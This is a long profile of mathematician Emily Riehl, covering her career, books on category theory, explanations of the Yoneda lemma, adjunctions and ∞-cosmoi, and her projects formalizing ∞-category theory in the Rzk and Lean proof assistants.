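# Emily Riehl: Category Theorist and Advocate of Formal Proof

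## Who is Emily Riehl, and what path did her career take?

Emily Riehl is an American mathematician and the Kelly Miller Professor of Mathematics at Johns Hopkins University. She works on higher category theory, which studies mathematical objects through the relations between them, the relations between those relations, and so on. She also works on homotopy type theory, a formal language for mathematics in which the basic objects behave like spaces. Specialists know her best for the foundations of ∞-category theory that she developed with Dominic Verity of Macquarie University in Australia, and for her textbooks. More recently, she has argued that mathematicians should write more of their proofs in a form that a computer can check.

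People outside mathematics are more likely to have come across Riehl in a video or on the radio. Her press list, *Media*, includes a WIRED video of her explaining infinity at five levels of difficulty, and comments to Quanta on truth and proof in the age of AI. The American radio program Science Friday has featured her in one segment on mathematical careers and another on "vibe-proving", the use of AI to produce proofs. In *Emily Riehl on Topology, Categories, and the Future of Mathematics*, an episode of Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape, the conversation moves from the deformation of shapes to category theory. She has also lectured on YouTube about the stable marriage problem, which is to pair off two groups so that no two people would both prefer each other to their partners.

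### The basic ideas

A category consists of objects, arrows between them, and a rule for composing arrows. An arrow from x to y followed by an arrow from y to z gives an arrow from x to z. Three arrows in a row give the same result however they are bracketed, and every object has an identity arrow, which leaves any arrow it is composed with unchanged. In the usual first example, the objects are sets and the arrows are functions. Adding one to a whole number and then doubling the result gives the function that sends n to 2(n + 1).

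A functor maps one category to another, sending objects to objects and arrows to arrows, and preserves identities and composition. For example, one functor sends every set to the set of ordered pairs of its elements, and every function f to the function that applies f to both entries of a pair. It preserves composition because applying f to both entries and then g to both gives the same result as applying "f, then g" to both.

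Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane introduced this language in their 1945 paper "General Theory of Natural Equivalences". Many early readers wondered whether it was mathematics at all, Riehl said in the Quanta Magazine interview *Conducting the Mathematical Orchestra From the Middle*. Equivalence, named in the paper's title, is the idea that matters most for her own work. The sets {a, b, c} and {1, 2, 3} are not equal, since they have different elements, but they are interchangeable for most purposes. An equivalence between them is a way of matching their elements one to one, and there are six of these. Two sets are either equal or not, but an equivalence requires saying which of the six matchings is meant, because a later step may come out differently for another. This is why Riehl told Quanta Magazine that an equivalence "should be recorded as additional data".

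Riehl begins *Could ∞-Category Theory Be Taught to Undergraduates?* (2023) with paths in a space, the easiest introduction to ∞-categories. The points of the space are the objects, and an arrow from x to y is a path that takes one unit of time to travel. To compose two paths, one travels the first and then the second, each at double speed. Suppose three paths p, q and r are laid end to end. If one composes p with q first and then adds r, p and q get a quarter of the time each and r gets half. If one composes q with r first, p gets half and q and r get a quarter each. The two results follow the same route with different timing, so they are not equal, and points and paths do not form a category in the strict sense.

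They fail only slightly, though, because one can gradually slide the first timetable into the second. That sliding is an arrow between arrows. Two different slidings may have a further sliding between them, and so on without end. An ∞-category has arrows at all of these levels, with composition defined only up to equivalence. Every path in the example also has a reverse, but arrows in an ∞-category need not. If the objects are spaces and the arrows are continuous maps, most arrows have no reverse.

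In *Synthetic Perspectives on Higher Structures*, her slides for a 2026 lecture, Riehl defines a higher category by replacing an ordinary category's set of objects and sets of arrows with spaces, and by weakening composition. Two composable arrows in an ordinary category have exactly one composite. In a higher category, as Riehl explains in the accompanying article, *Synthetic perspectives on spaces and categories*, they have a contractible space of composites, meaning a space that can be shrunk continuously to a point. Any two composites are then linked by a path, and any two such paths by a path between paths, so it doesn't matter which composite is chosen.

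A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a precise formal language, and formalization means writing definitions, theorems and proofs in that language. The checking is extremely literal. Lean, a widely used proof assistant, defines addition of natural numbers by recursion on the second number: n + 0 is n, and n + (m + 1) is (n + m) + 1. The equation n + 0 = n therefore follows directly from the definition, but 0 + n = n has to be proved by induction. It holds for n = 0 by definition, and if 0 + n = n, then 0 + (n + 1) = (0 + n) + 1 = n + 1. Hardly any mathematician would write this argument on paper, but in a formal proof someone has to write it at least once, after which everyone else can reuse it.

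### From Illinois to Johns Hopkins

Riehl grew up in Bloomington-Normal, Illinois, and settled on mathematics early. She told Quanta Magazine that she first learned that mathematician was a job when she was nine, from Jeff Goldblum's character in *Jurassic Park*. According to WGLT's *Johns Hopkins Mathematician from B-N Breaks Barriers and Wins Research Grant* (2020), Carol Benson, one of her high school teachers, realized that Riehl might want to become a mathematician about a year before Riehl did. On Benson's advice, she took courses at Illinois State University while still in high school. In 2002 she won third place in the Intel Science Talent Search, a national high school competition. The following year she published two research papers outside category theory, one on intersections of polynomials and one on maps between balls.

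Riehl earned her bachelor's degree at Harvard in 2006. Her senior thesis, "Lubin-Tate formal groups and local class field theory", was in number theory rather than category theory, her eventual field. Local class field theory uses only the properties of a number system, such as the p-adic numbers, to describe the larger systems that contain it and whose symmetries over it form a commutative group. Riehl lists Frank Calegari as her thesis adviser in her CV. Benedict Gross, another number theorist at Harvard, was also a mentor, and years later wrote an introductory probability book with her and Joe Harris.

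Riehl told Quanta Magazine that, as an undergraduate, she never felt sure she had an argument completely right if it relied on geometric intuition or a mental picture. She liked abstract algebra because its proofs satisfied her, and she said category theory "is like that to the nth degree". This remark is about which kinds of argument she trusts herself to follow. It doesn't by itself explain her later interest in computer-checked proof, since many algebraists who feel the same way have never used a proof assistant.

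Riehl went to Cambridge on a Churchill Scholarship for Part III of the Mathematical Tripos, a one-year advanced course, which she finished with distinction in 2007. Martin Hyland supervised her essay there, "Higher category theory". She then completed her PhD at the University of Chicago in 2011 under the algebraic topologist J. Peter May.

Riehl's Chicago thesis, "Algebraic model structures", is in homotopy theory, the study of spaces up to continuous deformation. Model structures, a standard tool in the field, were introduced by Daniel Quillen in the 1960s. A model structure consists of a class of maps to be treated as equivalences and two other classes, the fibrations and cofibrations. Its axioms guarantee that certain problems of extending or lifting a map always have a solution. For example, given a walk along a circular track and a starting point on an endless spiral ramp above it,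 there is a walk on the ramp that stays directly above the first one. Because the ramp has width, there are many such walks. An ordinary model structure guarantees only that some lift exists. Riehl made the choice of lift part of the structure, so that a fibration comes with a rule for solving its lifting problems. She proved that "cofibrantly generated" model structures, which are generated from a set of basic maps and include most of those in common use, can carry this extra structure.

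Fifteen years later, in the 2026 article, Riehl derives a basic principle for reasoning about paths from a continuous choice of solutions to a lifting problem in Quillen's model structure. The surrounding language has changed a good deal, but the lifting problems are recognizably the ones from graduate school.

From 2011 to 2015 she was back at Harvard as a Benjamin Peirce Fellow and a National Science Foundation postdoctoral fellow, with the topologist Michael Hopkins as her mentor. She taught a graduate course, "Categorical Homotopy Theory", and an undergraduate course, "Category Theory in Context", and later used both titles for books. In 2012 she and Verity began the series of papers that led to their joint book.

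Johns Hopkins hired Riehl as an assistant professor in July 2015. She became an associate professor in 2019, a full professor in 2022 and the Kelly Miller Professor in July 2024. The grants in her CV roughly show how her interests changed over the same period. A National Science Foundation grant that began in 2015 was for "reimagining" the foundations of infinite-dimensional category theory, and a larger one from 2017 was for foundations that do not depend on any particular construction of ∞-categories. In 2020 she joined a US Army-funded project on "certifiable automated reasoning" with Arthur Jaffe, Mikhail Lukin and Zhenghan Wang, and in 2021 an Air Force-funded one on homotopy type theory. Machine reasoning was therefore at least nominally part of her research agenda before ChatGPT was released.

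### Honors and service

In January 2020, Johns Hopkins gave Riehl its President's Frontier Award, which provides $250,000 to researchers the university expects to become leaders in their fields. Her award lecture was titled "A formal language for ∞-category theory". The Association for Women in Mathematics awarded her the 2021 Joan and Joseph Birman Research Prize in Topology and Geometry for foundational work in category theory and homotopy theory. The American Mathematical Society made her a Fellow in its class of 2022, citing her research, exposition, and communication in higher category theory. She has held Simons Fellowships, which pay for time away from teaching to do research, in 2022 and 2026.

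Exposition is an important part of Riehl's work. Mathematicians tend to earn their reputations by proving new theorems. When Quanta Magazine raised this with Riehl, she said that she sometimes thinks of herself as a "categorical consultant", and that her greatest satisfaction has come less from her theorems than from playing a supporting role that others find valuable.

The London Mathematical Society (LMS) also emphasized her gifts as an expositor when it named her its Hardy Lecturer for 2025. The lectureship, which commemorates the number theorist G. H. Hardy, brings a mathematician to Britain for about two weeks to give a main lecture and at least six others around the country. She visited Cardiff on June 27. Harvey (2025), in *Insights from the LMS Hardy Lectureship 2025 at Cardiff University*, noted that Hardy's description of mathematics had inspired Riehl as a girl. The LMS announced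 her main lecture as "Could ∞-category theory be taught to undergraduates or to a computer?" According to her abstract, experts have not found a way for newcomers to become proficient quickly, and proofs that use ∞-categories are hard to formalize. She proposes a radical solution to both problems, which is to change the formal system in which mathematicians develop the subject.

She took the same theme to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia, the discipline's main international meeting. The Max Planck Institute for Mathematics lists her among the speakers in *Dennis Gaitsgory Plenary Speaker at ICM 2026*. A program committee chooses the speakers. The International Mathematical Union normally keeps the committee members' names secret until the opening ceremony, except for the chair's, because invitations are so prestigious that people have always tried to influence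 the choice. Riehl dedicated her slides to E. Graham Evans, her coauthor on one of her 2003 papers, to Gross, and to the topologist Jack Morava, a colleague at Johns Hopkins.

Much of Riehl's service to the profession involves helping mathematicians talk to one another. She co-hosts the n-Category Café, a long-running group blog on category theory and related fields, and co-organizes an online seminar on homotopy type theory, according to the Pacific Institute for the Mathematical Sciences' *Emily Riehl*. She also co-founded Spectra, an association for LGBT mathematicians. She told Quanta Magazine that no visible online association of that kind had existed before, and that she thought its most powerful feature was the "outlist", a public list of volunteers whom students and postdocs can ask what it is like to work at a particular university or live in a particular city. In October 2025, Riehl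 announced in *CT2026 + DV60, July 2026, Baltimore* that Johns Hopkins would host the International Category Theory Conference from July 13 to 18, 2026, the week before the congress, with both in-person and remote participation.

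## What do her books contribute to category theory?

Riehl lists four books on her website. *Categorical Homotopy Theory* (2014), a research monograph, reconciles two rival accounts of homotopy limits and colimits, which combine spaces in a way that respects continuous deformation. *Fat Chance* (2019), written with Gross and Harris, introduces beginners to probability and accompanies an online edX course. The other two books are more relevant here. *Category Theory in Context* (2016) introduces ordinary category theory through its uses elsewhere in mathematics. In *Elements of ∞-Category Theory* (2022), Riehl and Verity rebuild the foundations of infinite-dimensional category theory.

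### Category theory through examples

*Category Theory in Context* grew out of a Harvard course of the same name, which Riehl taught again in her first year at Johns Hopkins. Before she started writing, she asked a category theory mailing list and readers of the n-Category Café blog for examples of categorical ideas used in other fields. In a post announcing the book there, Riehl (2016) credits more than 50 people with individual contributions. She put draft sections online as she finished them, and strangers emailed her lists of errors.

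Riehl told Knudson and Lamb in *Episode 19* of their podcast My Favorite Theorem that the intended readers are mathematicians in other disciplines. She thinks some of them need category theory more than others. She said algebraic geometers can no longer define their basic objects without it, but people who study partial differential equations can still define theirs.

The chapter on the Yoneda lemma starts with graph coloring. An n-coloring of a graph gives each vertex one of n colors so that linked vertices get different colors. In the complete graph on n vertices, every vertex is linked to every other but not to itself. A map of graphs must send linked vertices to linked vertices, so an n-coloring of a graph G is the same thing as a map from G to the complete graph, and a question about colorings becomes a question about maps into one particular object.

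The Yoneda lemma is the main theorem about descriptions of this kind. Fix an object A in a category. Hom(A,X) is the set of arrows from A to X, and Hom(A,−) is the functor that sends each object X to this set. It sends an arrow g from X to Y to the function that takes an arrow from A to X and follows it with g. Let F be any functor from the category to sets. A natural transformation from Hom(A,−) to F consists of a function from Hom(A,X) to F(X) for every object X. These functions must be compatible with the arrows of the category: applying the function for X and then moving along g gives the same result as moving along g and then applying the function for Y. If Nat stands for the set of natural transformations, the lemma is

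Nat(Hom(A,−), F) ≅ F(A).

A natural transformation on the left side includes a function for every object in the category, but a single element x of F(A) determines all of them. This x is the result of applying the transformation to the identity arrow of A. Any arrow f from A to X is the identity followed by f, so compatibility forces the transformation to send f to F(f)(x). Conversely, every x in F(A) gives a natural transformation by the same formula.

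If F is Hom(B,−), then by the lemma, natural transformations from Hom(A,−) to Hom(B,−) correspond to arrows from B to A. So A and B are isomorphic if their arrows to all objects match up compatibly. Riehl explained on the podcast that a mathematical object is determined by its relationships to all others of its type. She takes a similar view of what mathematical objects are. She told Mindscape that the natural numbers are the thing on which one can define functions by recursion, though she wasn't sure how this fits with her feeling that they are real.

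Math3ma's *The Yoneda Lemma* notes that people sometimes describe the lemma as a generalization of Cayley's theorem, which says that every group is a copy of a group of permutations. A group G can be seen as a category with a single object A and one arrow for each element of G, where composing arrows means multiplying elements. Hom(A,−) then amounts to the set G, on which each element h acts by sending g to hg. If F is also Hom(A,−), a natural transformation is a function φ from G to itself with φ(hg) = hφ(g). By the Yoneda lemma, there is exactly one such function for each element x of G, and the formula in the proof shows that it sends g to gx. Multiplying by the inverse of x undoes this, so the function is a permutation of G. Different elements give different permutations, and multiplying by x and then by y is the same as multiplying by xy, which proves Cayley's theorem. For the numbers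 0, 1 and 2 with addition modulo 3, six of the 27 functions from the set to itself are permutations, and three of those satisfy the condition on φ: adding 0, adding 1 and adding 2.

A colleague gave Riehl an example from linear algebra. The row operation that adds twice the first row of a matrix to the second works on two-row matrices with any number of columns, and it is compatible with multiplication on the right by any other matrix. Applied to the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), it gives a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (2, 1). Multiplying any two-row matrix on the left by this one performs the row operation. As in the proof of the lemma, the result for the identity determines the result for every other two-row matrix.

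### An adjunction, with numbers

One chapter is devoted to adjunctions. An adjunction is a pair of functors in opposite directions that match arrows in one category with arrows in another. For example, over the field with three elements (0, 1 and 2 with arithmetic modulo 3), the free functor turns a set into a vector space that has the set's elements as a basis. It turns the set {s, t} into the space of all combinations as + bt, which has 3 × 3 = 9 vectors. The forgetful functor goes the other way, from a vector space to its set of vectors.

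A one-dimensional space over the field has three vectors. A function from {s, t} to these vectors has three choices for s and three for t, so there are 9 functions. A linear map from the free space must send as + bt to a times the value of s plus b times the value of t, so its values at s and t determine it. There are therefore also 9 linear maps, out of 3⁹ = 19,683 functions between the two sets of vectors. For example, the function that sends s to 1 and t to 2 matches the linear map that sends as + bt to a + 2b. The same matching works for every set and every vector space over the field. The free functor is called the left adjoint and the forgetful functor the right adjoint.

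Two natural transformations, the unit and the counit, contain all of this information. The unit sends each element of a set to the corresponding basis vector of the free space. The counit evaluates a formal combination of vectors. If [v] is the formal symbol for a vector v, the counit sends 2[1] + [2] to 2 + 2, which is 1 modulo 3. Replacing v with [v] and then evaluating gives v back. Similarly, replacing as + bt with a[s] + b[t] and then evaluating gives as + bt back. These two facts are the triangle identities, which Riehl and Verity use to define adjunctions between ∞-categories.

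On the podcast, Riehl used an adjunction to prove that a(b + c) = ab + ac. Let A, B and C be sets with a, b and c elements. Write B + C for their disjoint union and A × B for the set of pairs. A function from A × (B + C) to a set X corresponds to a function from B + C to the set of functions from A to X. That function consists of one function on B and another on C, which correspond to functions from A × B to X and from A × C to X. Together these give a function from (A × B) + (A × C) to X. A × (B + C) and (A × B) + (A × C) therefore have the same functions to every X, so by the Yoneda lemma they are isomorphic and have the same number of elements. The same steps prove that tensor products of vector spaces distribute over direct sums.

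One can accept that a(b + c) = ab + ac without the Yoneda lemma. Weiss (2018), in *Category Theory in Context*, a review for the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), discusses the old complaint that category theory only generalizes what one can easily prove without it. Weiss thinks the book answers this complaint, because readers gradually see ideas pass in both directions between the abstract theory and the subjects they know. The complaint has some force for Cayley's theorem, which has a short direct proof. UniMath's *Cayley's theorem*, a page from a library of computer-checked mathematics, contains a direct proof and lists Riehl's derivation from the Yoneda lemma as still to be formalized. The lemma adds a single proof that covers both Cayley's theorem and the fact about row operations.

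This way of teaching suits readers who already know the examples. Logic Matters, a site with a guide to introductory texts, calls the book outstanding but more challenging than Tom Leinster's *Basic Category Theory*, partly because it assumes more mathematics. Riehl seems to accept the trade-off. She told Knudson and Lamb that one could teach category theory to undergraduates on day one, but appreciating what it is for takes some mathematical sophistication. The book has still become a common starting point. The MAA's reviewer of Denis-Charles Cisinski's textbook on higher categories thought that book would be very hard to read without something like the first few chapters of Riehl's.

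### One theory for many models

Proving theorems about ∞-categories requires a precise definition, and there are several competing ones, called models. The most widely used is the quasi-category, which consists of points, arrows, triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional counterparts. Any two arrows that lie end to end must be two sides of some triangle, whose third side is a composite of them. Similar rules apply in higher dimensions. André Joyal and Jacob Lurie developed category theory for quasi-categories. In *Elements of ∞-categories*, a review of Riehl and Verity's book, Weibel (2023) credits Lurie's 2009 book *Higher Topos Theory* with making quasi-categories the standard example.

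But a proof about triangles and tetrahedra doesn't automatically apply to other models. In her slides for a talk on *Elements of ∞-Category Theory*, her book with Verity, Riehl points out some odd consequences. David Kazhdan and Yakov Varshavsky wrote a paper proving the Yoneda lemma for another model, complete Segal spaces, although Lurie had already extended much of ordinary category theory to quasi-categories. Carlos Simpson gave a three-hour lecture course on ∞-categories and didn't define them until the second half of the second lecture. Other mathematicians had already proved that the models have the same homotopy theory. In *Fibrations and Yoneda's lemma in an ∞-cosmos* (2015), Riehl and Verity consider whether one can also develop the models' category theory without choosing a model.

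Their solution is to avoid looking inside ∞-categories wherever possible. They write axioms for the universe in which ∞-categories live, and call any universe that satisfies them an ∞-cosmos. Its objects are by definition the ∞-categories. For any two of them, A and B, the functors from A to B are the points of a quasi-category, Fun(A,B). An ∞-cosmos also has a class of functors called isofibrations, modeled on functors along which one can lift equivalences. It must have certain limits too, including a one-point ∞-category, 1, and an ∞-category of diagrams of any given shape in A. An element of A is a functor from 1 to A. Quasi-categories form an ∞-cosmos, and so do complete Segal spaces and ordinary categories.

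Most of the work takes place in a simpler structure, the homotopy 2-category. *Infinity Category Theory from Scratch* (Riehl and Verity 2016), the notes for a lecture course, explains how to form it. The construction keeps the ∞-categories and the functors. Two arrows from a functor f to a functor g count as the same natural transformation if they are two sides of a triangle in Fun(A,B) whose third side is an identity. Everything in higher dimensions is discarded. Composition then obeys exact equations, as it does for ordinary categories, functors and natural transformations. A functor is an equivalence in the homotopy 2-category exactly when it is one in the ∞-cosmos. Riehl and Verity call it "a bit of a surprise" that so much survives.

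In this setting, an adjunction consists of functors f from B to A and u from A to B, a unit η from the identity of B to uf, and a counit ε from fu to the identity of A. Here uf means f followed by u. The triangle identities are

uε · ηu = id_u and εf · fη = id_f.

They are the same two equations as for free vector spaces. Lurie's definition in *Higher Topos Theory* looks quite different, because it encodes both functors in a single fibration over an arrow.

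One theorem that follows quickly is that right adjoints preserve terminal elements. A terminal element is one to which every element has an essentially unique arrow. For example, every set has exactly one function to a one-element set. Riehl and Verity define a terminal element of A as a functor t from 1 to A that is right adjoint to the only functor from A to 1. To prove the theorem, they first show that adjunctions compose. The unit of the composite is the unit of one adjunction followed by the unit of the other, and the counits combine similarly. The triangle identities for the composite then follow from those for the two parts.

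Suppose that u, from A to B, is right adjoint to f, and that t is terminal in A. Then the composite functor B → A → 1, whose first step is f, has a right adjoint ut, the composite of t and u. There is only one functor from B to 1, so ut is terminal in B. For example, the forgetful functor from vector spaces to sets sends the zero vector space, which is terminal, to a one-element set. The proof doesn't use triangles or tetrahedra, so it covers every ∞-cosmos.

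Some theorems depend on the details of one model, and for these Riehl and Verity use translations called biequivalences. A biequivalence maps one ∞-cosmos to another and preserves isofibrations and the required limits. Every ∞-category in the target must be equivalent to the translation of one in the source, and the functors between two ∞-categories must form a quasi-category equivalent to the one formed by the functors between their translations. Translation preserves adjunctions because they are defined by equations. For a biequivalence the converse also holds, so if a translated functor has an adjoint, the original has one too. *A Synthetic Perspective on (∞,1)-Category Theory* (2022) summarizes the resulting Model Independence Theorem with the slogan that equivalent ∞-cosmoses have equivalent ∞-category theories.

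Some true statements can become false when translated from one model of ∞-categories to another. For example, "This ∞-category has a single object" can be true of one ∞-category and false of an equivalent one. Riehl compares this with the philosopher Paul Benacerraf's example that 17 has exactly seventeen members, which is true in some constructions of the natural numbers and false in others. She and Verity therefore adapt Michael Makkai's formal language, which restricts the use of equality, and prove that changing models never changes the truth of a statement written in it.

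### Better proofs than Lurie's?

Riehl described the book to Quanta Magazine as partly a "user-friendly rewrite of Lurie". She said the theorems were the same, but the proofs were very different and, she thought, better. She also suspected that Lurie would have liked to work without a model. She said the ideas were so new that other mathematicians wouldn't believe the proofs until he chose one.

The claim about the theorems holds for the basic theory, because in the ∞-cosmos of quasi-categories, Riehl and Verity's definitions are equivalent to Joyal and Lurie's. But Lurie's works cover much more. In their 2016 notes, Riehl and Verity called the existing theory of quasi-categories "considerably more expansive" than theirs, adding in a footnote that they were not finished yet. Their book, published six years later, is still mostly about foundations, such as adjunctions, limits, the Yoneda lemma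 and Kan extensions, whereas *Higher Topos Theory* goes on to develop a large theory of ∞-topoi. Riehl and Verity go further in one respect, because their proofs also apply to some models in which arrows between arrows need not be reversible.

Weibel appreciated the book's many model-independent proofs of results that others had proved only for quasi-categories, but he was less convinced that it was user-friendly. He found it terse and too advanced for a graduate course, and said that following the proofs often requires the material in its six appendices, which take up more than 200 of its 759 pages. Cambridge University Press, its publisher, presents it as a first introduction for readers with a strong background in ordinary category theory. Whether the book's proofs are better also depends partly on whether one counts the earlier work they rely on. The proof about terminal elements is a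 few lines long only because someone has already shown, by working with simplices, that quasi-categories satisfy the axioms.

The axioms also refer to quasi-categories, since they require Fun(A,B) to be one. The definition of a quasi-category doesn't depend on ∞-cosmoi, so this isn't circular. Riehl notes in her slides that any of the four main models could play this role for the others. Still, a reader has to learn one model before learning the model-independent theory. *A Synthetic Perspective on (∞,1)-Category Theory* asks whether one could instead work in a language that respects equivalence from the start, which is the aim of Riehl's work with Michael Shulman on type theory.

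### The viola section

Riehl wrote in her blog post that the final round of editing for *Category Theory in Context* had taken up "a ton of research time" over several dispiriting months. She thought it was important to step back occasionally and share ideas she found compelling with a wider audience. In the Quanta interview, she called herself a "categorical consultant" and cited the topologist Bill Thurston, who had reassured a student worried about not measuring up to Gauss that mathematics is a community endeavor in which everyone has a part.

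Riehl, who grew up playing the viola, compares category theory to an orchestra's viola section. If the violas stopped playing, she told Knudson and Lamb, no main theme would disappear, but the orchestra would sound horrible and listeners wouldn't know why. She picked a movement of Benjamin Britten's *Simple Symphony* to go with her theorem about adjoints because the violas briefly get the tune in it.

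## How did she come to computer-checked proof, and what has she formalized?

In *Thoughts on the future of type theory in mathematics* (2026), a lecture to type theorists, Riehl says that when she earned her PhD she could not state the axioms of set theory and had little interest in foundations. She knew some people who worked on homotopy type theory, and she began to hear about it at seminars and conferences. Then she started a few projects of her own, partly out of curiosity and partly "to have something to say" at the conferences that were inviting her.

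In 2017 she and Michael Shulman published "A type theory for synthetic ∞-categories", which introduced simplicial type theory. "Synthetic" means that the theory takes ∞-categories as basic instead of building them out of sets, much as Euclid reasons about points and lines without using coordinates.

### Three type theories

Simplicial type theory extends homotopy type theory, which is a kind of dependent type theory. In dependent type theory, every term has a type. For example, the term 17 has the type of natural numbers. Types can also depend on terms. For each natural number n there is a type of n-by-n matrices, and the identity matrices form a family with one member in each of these types. Statements are types too, and their terms are their proofs. A proof that P implies Q is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. To check a proof, a computer only has to check that a term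 has the stated type.

For any x and y in a type A, there is a type x = y, whose terms are proofs that x and y are equal. The rules for these types, devised by Per Martin-Löf, start with one proof, called reflexivity, that x = x. In *How I became seduced by univalent foundations*, Riehl (2022) explains path induction, the rule for using these proofs. To prove something about every x, y and proof p that x = y, it is enough to prove it when y is x and p is reflexivity. For example, to turn every proof of x = y into a proof of y = x, one only has to say what happens to reflexivity. In that case the reversed equation is still x = x, which reflexivity proves.

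These rules allow two proofs of the same equation to differ. Homotopy type theory uses this freedom to treat a type as a space, its terms as points, and a proof that x = y as a path from x to y. A proof that two such proofs are equal is a path between paths, and so on upward, so every type is automatically an ∞-groupoid, which is an ∞-category whose arrows can all be reversed. Vladimir Voevodsky's univalence axiom adds that proofs of equality between two types correspond to equivalences between them. The sets {a, b, c} and {1, 2, 3}, taken as types, are then equal in six different ways, one for each matching of their elements. In Lean, any two proofs of the same equation are equal, so these types could be equal in at most one way. Lean is therefore incompatible with univalence, so people who work on homotopy type theory mostly use Agda, Rocq or experimental systems.

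Paths always have reverses, but arrows in an ∞-category may not, so Riehl and Shulman added a directed interval, an abstract line from 0 to 1 whose points come in order. An arrow from x to y in a type A is a function from this interval to A that takes 0 to x and 1 to y. A function from a triangle to A represents one arrow as a composite of two others. A type is a pre-∞-category if any two arrows that lie end to end have a unique composite, where "unique" means that the composites form a contractible space. It is an ∞-category if, in addition, paths between two points correspond to isomorphisms between them.

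This definition involves only two arrows at a time, yet associativity follows from it. Riehl gives the argument in *Formalizing ∞-category theory in the Rzk proof assistant*. Let f, g and h be arrows end to end, and write gf for f followed by g. The arrows of A themselves form a pre-∞-category, in which an arrow from f to g is a square in A. There is a square from f to g and another from g to h. Their composite is a square from f to h whose other two sides are gf and hg. One way around this square is h(gf) and the other is (hg)f, so the two are equal.

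A theorem proved in the new type theory is also a theorem about ∞-categories built from sets. This is because one can interpret the theory's types as simplicial spaces, and those that satisfy the definition of an ∞-category are then complete Segal spaces, one of the standard models.

### Learning by teaching

Researchers in homotopy type theory often formalize their results while writing the paper. Riehl and Shulman could not, because no proof assistant at the time supported their interval and its associated types (Kudasov, Riehl and Weinberger, *Formalizing the ∞-Categorical Yoneda Lemma*, 2023).

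Riehl's first sustained work with a proof assistant seems to have been for students. In fall 2021 she taught a graduate course on homotopy type theory from a textbook by Egbert Rijke. Her project page, *Formalization*, lists ten problem sets she wrote for it in Agda, along with a short tutorial. Riehl says she did not understand some details in proofs well until she taught this course. She often evangelizes for type theory to other mathematicians, but does not consider herself an expert.

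She also says that these experiences made her a better mathematician. While revising *Category Theory in Context* for a second edition in 2026, she found that her exposure to type theory had prompted more significant changes than the few theorems she had learned since writing it. Other mathematicians credit formalization with making their written statements more precise, but Riehl gives at least as much credit to the language of type theory as to computer checking.

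In her 2023 essay *Could ∞-Category Theory Be Taught to Undergraduates?*, Riehl proposed replacing the subject's set-based foundations with a directed extension of homotopy type theory, which she argued would narrow the gap between ∞-categories and ordinary categories. Kudasov and colleagues present their formalization as a test of that claim.

### Three ways to formalize an ∞-category

A proof assistant needs a definition of ∞-categories, but papers on the subject often avoid giving one. In *Prospects for formalizing the theory of weak infinite-dimensional categories*, Riehl cites a 2003 preprint in which Lurie reviewed the subject informally and left experts to fill in the details in whichever framework they preferred. She sees three ways around this problem.

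The strategy she calls analytic is to pick one set-based model, usually quasi-categories, and prove everything using its triangles and tetrahedra. When she gave the talk, Mathlib, Lean's main library, already had the definition of a quasi-category but very few theorems about it. A definition that nobody uses can be wrong without anyone noticing. In 2025 Joël Riou found that Mathlib's definition of Kan complexes, which play the role of ∞-groupoids in this model, was wrong. Lean had accepted the definition because it was well formed, even though it described the wrong thing.

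The axiomatic strategy is to formalize Riehl and Verity's ∞-cosmoi, or something similar, and prove theorems from the axioms. The synthetic strategy is to work in a purpose-built language such as simplicial type theory, which requires its own proof assistant. Riehl has worked on both strategies.

### The Yoneda lemma in five weeks

Riehl, Nikolai Kudasov and Jonathan Weinberger formalized the ∞-categorical Yoneda lemma between March 12 and April 17, 2023, using Rzk, a proof assistant Kudasov wrote for simplicial type theory. They describe their results as the first from ∞-category theory to be formalized.

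In their version, a is a point of a pre-∞-category A, and B is a family of types B(x), one for each point x of A. The family is covariant, which means that for each arrow f from x to y and each u in B(x), exactly one lift of f starts at u. The lift ends at an element of B(y), written f⁎u. The lemma is that families of functions φ from Hom(a,x) to B(x) correspond to elements of B(a).

The proof follows the ordinary one, matching φ with its value at the identity arrow of a, and u with the family that sends each arrow f to f⁎u. For ordinary categories, one also has to check that the family built from u is compatible with arrows. In a set-based model of ∞-categories, this compatibility involves an infinite amount of data rather than a single condition. In simplicial type theory, it is automatic. Applying φ at every point along a lift of f gives another lift of f, and because only one lift has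 that starting point, it must end where compatibility requires. Riehl therefore calls the proof a simplification of the standard argument. For comparison, the project's repository also includes a Lean proof of the ordinary lemma, which Sina Hazratpour wrote for an introductory proofs course at Johns Hopkins.

The formalization also exposed a mistake in the 2017 paper. Riehl and Shulman had stated that a type A is a pre-∞-category exactly when its arrows out of a fixed point form a covariant family. Their proof of one direction cited a lemma that took the conclusion as a hypothesis. Kudasov and colleagues concede that Riehl and Shulman could have caught this themselves, but say that formalization made it "entirely transparent". They also gave a new proof of the proposition, which is true.

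Another of Riehl's papers from 2017, written with Kathryn Hess, Magdalena Kędziorek and Brooke Shipley, contained an incorrect proof about transferring model structures from one category to another. She, Kędziorek and Richard Garner later published a correction. She doesn't mention the error in her account of how she came to type theory, so calling it a motive would be a guess.

According to Kudasov, Sim and Ahrens (2026), in *Rzk*, Rzk's main library has since grown to more than 25,000 lines and covers adjunctions, limits and colimits, among other topics. They also found two bugs in released versions of the program that made its checking unsound. In one, Rzk treated two equality types as the same without comparing their underlying types. They fixed both bugs, and one fix required changes to part of the library. The bugs cast little doubt on the Yoneda lemma, whose proof fits in a paragraph,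 but a long proof would depend more heavily on the checker.

Riehl also notes that Rzk is much less user-friendly than Lean, that Mathlib users cannot build on results proved in Rzk, and that its language cannot yet express every theorem about ∞-categories. She still prefers it for this kind of work, because the proofs are shorter and more about big ideas than fine details.

### One page in the book, nine months in Lean

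The ∞-cosmos project follows the axiomatic strategy in Lean. Riehl, Verity and Mario Carneiro launched it in September 2024. By early 2025, according to the slides *The ∞-cosmos project*, contributors had formalized the definition of an ∞-cosmos. Their next target was the homotopy 2-category, in which Riehl and Verity do most of their work on paper. To formalize it, they needed to collapse an ∞-category to an ordinary category, called its homotopy category.

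Carneiro and Riehl had already begun work on this in the summer of 2024. The nerve functor turns an ordinary category into a simplicial set, with the objects as points, the arrows as edges, the composable pairs of arrows as triangles, and so on. They wanted its left adjoint, which produces the homotopy category. *Formalizing colimits in Cat* (Carneiro and Riehl, 2025) describes how this became a project in itself. Mathlib had a general theorem that would have produced the adjoint, but the theorem requires the category of categories to have colimits, which are ways of gluing categories together. Mathlib had no proof that these colimits exist. Carneiro and Riehl found a proof in the literature, but it derives the colimits from the adjunction they were trying to construct, so they had to construct the adjunction directly.

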